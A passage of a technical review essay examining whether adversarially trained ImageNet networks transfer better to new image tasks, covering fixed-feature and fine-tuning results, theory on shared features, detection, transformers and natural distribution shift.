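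Results on Birdsnap suggest how large this effect is. With fixed features, the standard ResNet-50 scores 48.4%, and the networks trained with the five smallest budgets, from 0.01 to 0.25, score between 47.8% and 49.2% in no clear order. The best of the five beats the standard network by 0.8 points, but their average beats it by only 0.2. A bias of half a point would barely change the CIFAR results, but it is nearly as large as the typical gain from full fine-tuning.

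A stranger problem is that adversarial training at ε = 0.01 raises the widest network's fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.7% with standard training to 72.9%. This network is a ResNet-50 with layers four times as wide. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy for the other three architectures changes by about two points or less, and it falls for two of them. The widest network's accuracy rises by similar amounts on the aircraft, Birdsnap, food and scene datasets.

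Such a tiny perturbation seems unlikely to matter so much to one architecture and so little to the others. An unnoticed difference in how this standard network was trained seems a likelier cause, although Salman and colleagues describe a single training procedure for all their networks. Without the widest architecture, the best adversarially trained network still leads the best standard one by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. But the lead falls from 3.6 points to less than 0.2 on food and from 2.4 to 0.8 on Birdsnap, and the 2.8-point lead on scenes becomes a small deficit.

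The same network affects another of their findings, that extra width helps adversarially trained networks transfer but not standard ones. On CIFAR-100, the standard ResNet-50 scores 57.9% at normal width, 60.1% at double width and 57.7% at quadruple width. If the last score is low because of a problem with one training run, the contrast with adversarial training is much weaker.

### Few target images

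In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) used four released ResNet-50s rather than choosing among many perturbation budgets: one with standard training, one adversarially trained at l2 with ε = 3, and two at l∞ with ε = 4/255 and 8/255. They retrained the final layer and up to nine of the preceding blocks without adversarial perturbations, using anywhere from 100 images to the full training set. In all, they fine-tuned 14,400 networks.

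The table compares the standard network with the l2 network when three blocks are retrained. SVHN contains house numbers, Fashion-MNIST clothing, KMNIST handwritten Japanese characters, and MNIST handwritten digits.

| New task | 100 images | 400 images | 3,200 images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5 → 51.9 | 66.8 → 71.7 | 83.8 → 87.6 | 95.4 → 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 18.6 → 21.7 | 51.5 → 56.9 | 78.5 → 79.2 |
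| SVHN | 23.5 → 37.9 | 37.3 → 62.0 | 74.3 → 85.6 | 95.3 → 96.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.1 → 71.8 | 78.8 → 82.1 | 88.0 → 89.4 | 94.5 → 94.7 |
| KMNIST | 34.3 → 51.8 | 52.5 → 71.7 | 81.4 → 89.7 | 98.1 → 98.4 |
| MNIST | 68.7 → 83.8 | 88.1 → 94.3 | 96.4 → 98.1 | 99.2 → 99.4 |

Adversarial training helps most when labels are scarce and the new images look least like ImageNet. It adds almost 25 points with 400 SVHN images of house numbers, but less than one point on every task with the full training set. With the full set, a network trained from scratch beats both pretrained networks on SVHN, KMNIST and MNIST. The adversarially trained network also learns faster. With 3,200 images, it leads on all six tasks after both 11 and 21 passes through the data.

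All six datasets consist of tiny images that Utrera and colleagues enlarged. Salman and colleagues found that strong budgets help under these conditions, so the results may not extend to a set of 400 sharp bird photographs. Large l∞ budgets are less reliable even on tiny images. With the full CIFAR-100 training set, the network trained at 8/255 scores 76.1%, 2.4 points below the standard one. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 with the same budget beat its standard counterpart by 1.5 points after full fine-tuning, so the outcome also depends on the training procedure.

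The source models are almost certainly the same networks as three adversarially trained ResNet-50s that Taori and colleagues tested under natural shift, because their ImageNet accuracies match. The two l∞ networks classify the new photographs in ImageNetV2 far less accurately than a standard ResNet-50, and roughly as well as their clean accuracy predicts. A network can therefore transfer well to house numbers and handwriting without having any advantage on new photographs of the original classes.

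### Why the features might transfer

Salman and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy and robustness both help transfer, but that training for one tends to reduce the other. If so, a more accurate network should transfer better at a fixed perturbation budget ε, and a more robust one should transfer better at a fixed ImageNet accuracy. To test the first prediction, they adversarially trained six architectures at ε = 3 and fully fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variance in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for standard versions of the same architectures.

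An adversarially trained DenseNet-161 transfers better to Caltech-256 than its ImageNet accuracy suggests, but worse than a standard DenseNet-161. Its ImageNet accuracy is about 66%, roughly the same as a standard MobileNet-v2's, but it scores 84.4% on Caltech-256 and the MobileNet scores 76.5%. MobileNet-v2 is a much smaller design, which could account for part of that gap. The standard DenseNet-161 scores 86.2% on Caltech-256.

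It is less clear why the features are better at a given accuracy. Utrera and colleagues suggest that the reason is the adversarially trained networks' preference for shape over texture. After they retrained both networks on repainted ImageNet pictures, the l2 network scored 64.2% and the standard one 36.1%. But Salman and colleagues tested networks trained on repainted pictures from the start, which should have learned to ignore texture. These transferred worse than adversarially trained networks on every task they compared, so a preference for shape is at most part of the explanation.

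Utrera and colleagues also used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training image counted slightly more. For a training image a and a test image b, the estimate is

$$-\nabla L(a)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(b)$$

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. They fine-tuned both networks on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images and found the most influential one for each test image. It belonged to the test image's own class in 78.6% of cases for the adversarially trained network and 55.1% for the standard one. For one blue car, the most influential image was another blue car in the first network and a red truck in the second.

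The difference is much larger than the four-point gap in accuracy, so it doesn't just restate the accuracy result. It still describes the features more than it explains them, since any training method that groups images of the same class together would probably produce a similar pattern.

Resistance to worst-case perturbations may not be essential for better transfer. When Utrera and colleagues trained the source network with random Gaussian noise instead of adversarial perturbations, it transferred better than the standard network on all six tasks, though less well than the adversarially trained networks. Training with a one-step attack worked nearly as well as training with a twenty-step one.

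Xu and colleagues argue that the real cause of better transfer is regularisation, meaning any restriction that keeps a network's features simple. Adversarial training is one way to regularise, and they show that other ways can improve transfer while making a network easier to attack. For example, blurring the ImageNet training images improved their measure of transfer to CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy under attack. This also supports the idea that fine detail hinders transfer to CIFAR. In a related account, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, argue that adversarially trained features carry less information about the input and transfer better, but give lower accuracy on the original task.

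The measure that Xu and colleagues use makes their results look stronger than they are. It is

$$(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}})-(\mathrm{acc}^{\text{std}}_{\text{new}}-\mathrm{acc}^{\text{std}}_{\text{source}})$$

where "std" marks the standard network. Suppose that a standard network scores 70% on ImageNet and 75% on the new task, while a heavily regularised one scores 60% and 70%. The regularised network gets a score of +5, although it classifies five fewer images in every hundred correctly on the new task. Their theorem has the same limitation, because it bounds the difference between the losses on the two tasks, and a network can keep that difference small by doing badly on both. Xu and colleagues do report some cases in which simple regularisation also beat adversarial training in plain accuracy on the new task. Their argument is enough to show that robustness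 isn't necessary for good transfer, but it leaves open how much of the gain in other experiments comes from regularisation.

### A theory of shared features

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, prove that adversarial training can help transfer learning in a linear model. The model has T source tasks, each with two classes. An image in task t is x = yμₜ plus noise, where the label y is +1 or −1. The key assumption is that the class signals μₜ for all tasks, including the new one, lie in the same low-dimensional subspace of image space.

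1. For each source task, find the direction β that best separates its two classes.
2. Find the subspace that best fits all these directions.
3. Learn the new task using only that subspace, which takes far fewer labelled examples than using every pixel.

Adversarial training changes only the first step. If mₜ is the average of yx over the training images of task t, that step becomes

$$\min_{\|\beta\|_2\le 1}\ -\langle\beta,m_t\rangle+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$$

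where ‖β‖\* is the attack's dual norm, as in the regression theorem of Moayeri and colleagues.

Under an l2 attack, the solution is a vector of length 1 along mₜ if mₜ is longer than ε, and zero otherwise. The attack therefore filters out tasks with a weak signal. Suppose one task has a signal of length 5, another has a signal of length 1, and sampling noise adds an error of length 1 at right angles to each. The estimated direction is off by 11 degrees in the first task and 45 degrees in the second. Standard training gives both directions equal weight in step 2, but adversarial training with ε = 2 drops the less accurate one.

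Deng and colleagues prove that adversarial training reduces the error in estimating the shared subspace by a factor that grows with the strength of the clear tasks. The result requires a perturbation budget larger than the weak signals and smaller than the strong ones, and enough clear tasks to cover the whole subspace. If all the tasks are equally clear, adversarial training brings no gain because standard training is already close to the best possible.

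An l∞ attack filters pixels instead of tasks, by reducing the magnitude of every entry of mₜ by ε and setting the smallest entries to zero. This helps if each signal occupies only s of the p pixel values and s² is much smaller than p. An ordinary ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so s would have to be far below 388, which is fewer than most objects cover. Deng and colleagues note that images can become sparse after a suitable transformation, but the attack in the theorem would then have to act on the transformed values.

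ImageNet training also differs from the theorem's model in that a nonlinear network learns 1,000 classes at once. The theorem therefore shows one way that adversarial training could help, but not that it works this way in practice. In their experiments, Deng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet and tested its fixed features on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with l2 perturbations of up to ε = 1 raised accuracy from 73.0% to 82.8%. Adding the rest of ImageNet, with labels predicted by another network, raised accuracy to 78.8% without adversarial training and 87.8% with it. Each method evidently provides some benefit that the other doesn't, though CIFAR-10 is again the most favourable kind of target.

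### Object detection and segmentation

Detection and segmentation systems, which locate objects or label regions of an image, often start from an ImageNet classifier too. Salman and colleagues tried ResNet-50s adversarially trained with several l2 budgets as starting points for detecting objects on PASCAL VOC and COCO, and for outlining individual objects on COCO. The best adversarially trained network beat the standard one on all three tasks. But the standard ResNet-50 came from a software library whose networks are known to work less well in this detection system. On COCO detection, the ResNet-50 from the original release scored 0.07 points of average precision higher than the best adversarially trained network.

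Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, asked whether detection and segmentation systems built on adversarially trained models also withstand corrupted images. They fine-tuned four of the ResNet-50s from Salman and colleagues, trained with l2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, for detection on COCO and segmentation on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes. They then tested each system under 15 artificial corruptions, mainly measuring the share of its clean score that it lost.

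On ImageNet, the network trained at ε = 0.1 was the most accurate and the least affected by corruption. After fine-tuning, it still had the highest clean score but lost the largest share of it under corruption. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training doesn't help robustness carry over to new tasks. But networks trained with larger budgets lost a smaller share after fine-tuning, so the results fit the narrower conclusion that the ranking on ImageNet doesn't carry over.

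A larger budget can reduce the percentage lost on damaged images without producing a higher score on them. For example, a hypothetical system that scores 40 on clean images and loses 40% on damaged ones scores 24, while one that starts at 34 and loses 35% scores about 22. The corruptions are also synthetic rather than natural shifts. After fine-tuning, a standard Swin Transformer lost less than ResNet-50s of similar size that had trained on corrupted images, so a newer architecture may improve a detector more than a robustness method would.

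### Transformers and large pretrained models

Later work on transformers has mostly tested whether resistance to attack carries over to new tasks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* fine-tunes adversarially trained networks on flowers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, again with adversarial training, to preserve their accuracy under attack. These experiments don't show whether the networks would beat standard ones after ordinary fine-tuning.

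*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) starts from CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. It trains the encoder on web images and their captions, as in CLIP's original training, but with adversarial perturbations added to the images. It then tests the encoder on 14 other datasets without retraining, which is closer to a test of distribution shift than of transfer. Accuracy under attack averages 35.6%. A variant of the method averages 55.8% on clean images, better than TeCoA but worse than FARE, the two earlier ways of adapting CLIP. The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training remains a problem.

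*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, for simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input without changing their weights. Adversarial pretraining gives them the best possible resistance to attack on new tasks of the same family, which standard pretraining can't achieve even with unlimited data. But it can also lower clean accuracy on those tasks, even with unlimited data. The clean-accuracy gains that Salman and colleagues found with ResNets therefore may not carry over to large pretrained transformers.

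### Natural shift in the new task

A network fine-tuned to recognise birds in one country may later be used in another. Starting from an adversarially trained network could improve accuracy in the second country even if it barely improves it on the original test set. Salman et al. and Utrera et al. don't test this, because their test images come from the same datasets as their fine-tuning images. Yamada and Otani test fine-tuned networks under a synthetic shift, not a natural one.

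The closest evidence comes from *BREEDS* (2020), which groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and puts different subclasses in the training and test sets. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. This is a natural shift because the images are unmodified. Standard networks usually lose more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. Networks trained against l2 attacks often keep a larger share of their accuracy, though the improvement is never more than a few percentage points. Some are also slightly more accurate on the new subclasses than standard networks, so their τ is positive.

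Less accurate standard networks tend to keep a smaller share of their accuracy under distribution shift, as they do on ObjectNet. Adversarial training often raises that share even though it lowers clean accuracy, so a small positive ρ is plausible.

Retraining the final layer on the new subclasses helps adversarially trained networks more. On one of the four tasks, which covers 17 groups of living things, it nearly restores their original accuracy. This second gain comes from adapting to labelled examples, as in the experiments on aircraft and house numbers. The networks also learned the broad classes directly through adversarial training, so neither gain shows what happens when ordinary fine-tuning follows adversarial pretraining.

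Fine-tuning might preserve the benefit or erase it. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that, across more than 31,000 fine-tuned models and 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets, accuracy on the original data was generally the best predictor of accuracy on the shifted data. So where adversarial pretraining raises accuracy on the new task, as on CIFAR-10, it should usually bring at least a small gain on shifted data too. To test whether that gain is larger than the higher original accuracy predicts, researchers could take the networks that Salman and colleagues released, fine-tune them on CIFAR-10, and test them on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes, alongside enough standard networks to fit a trend.
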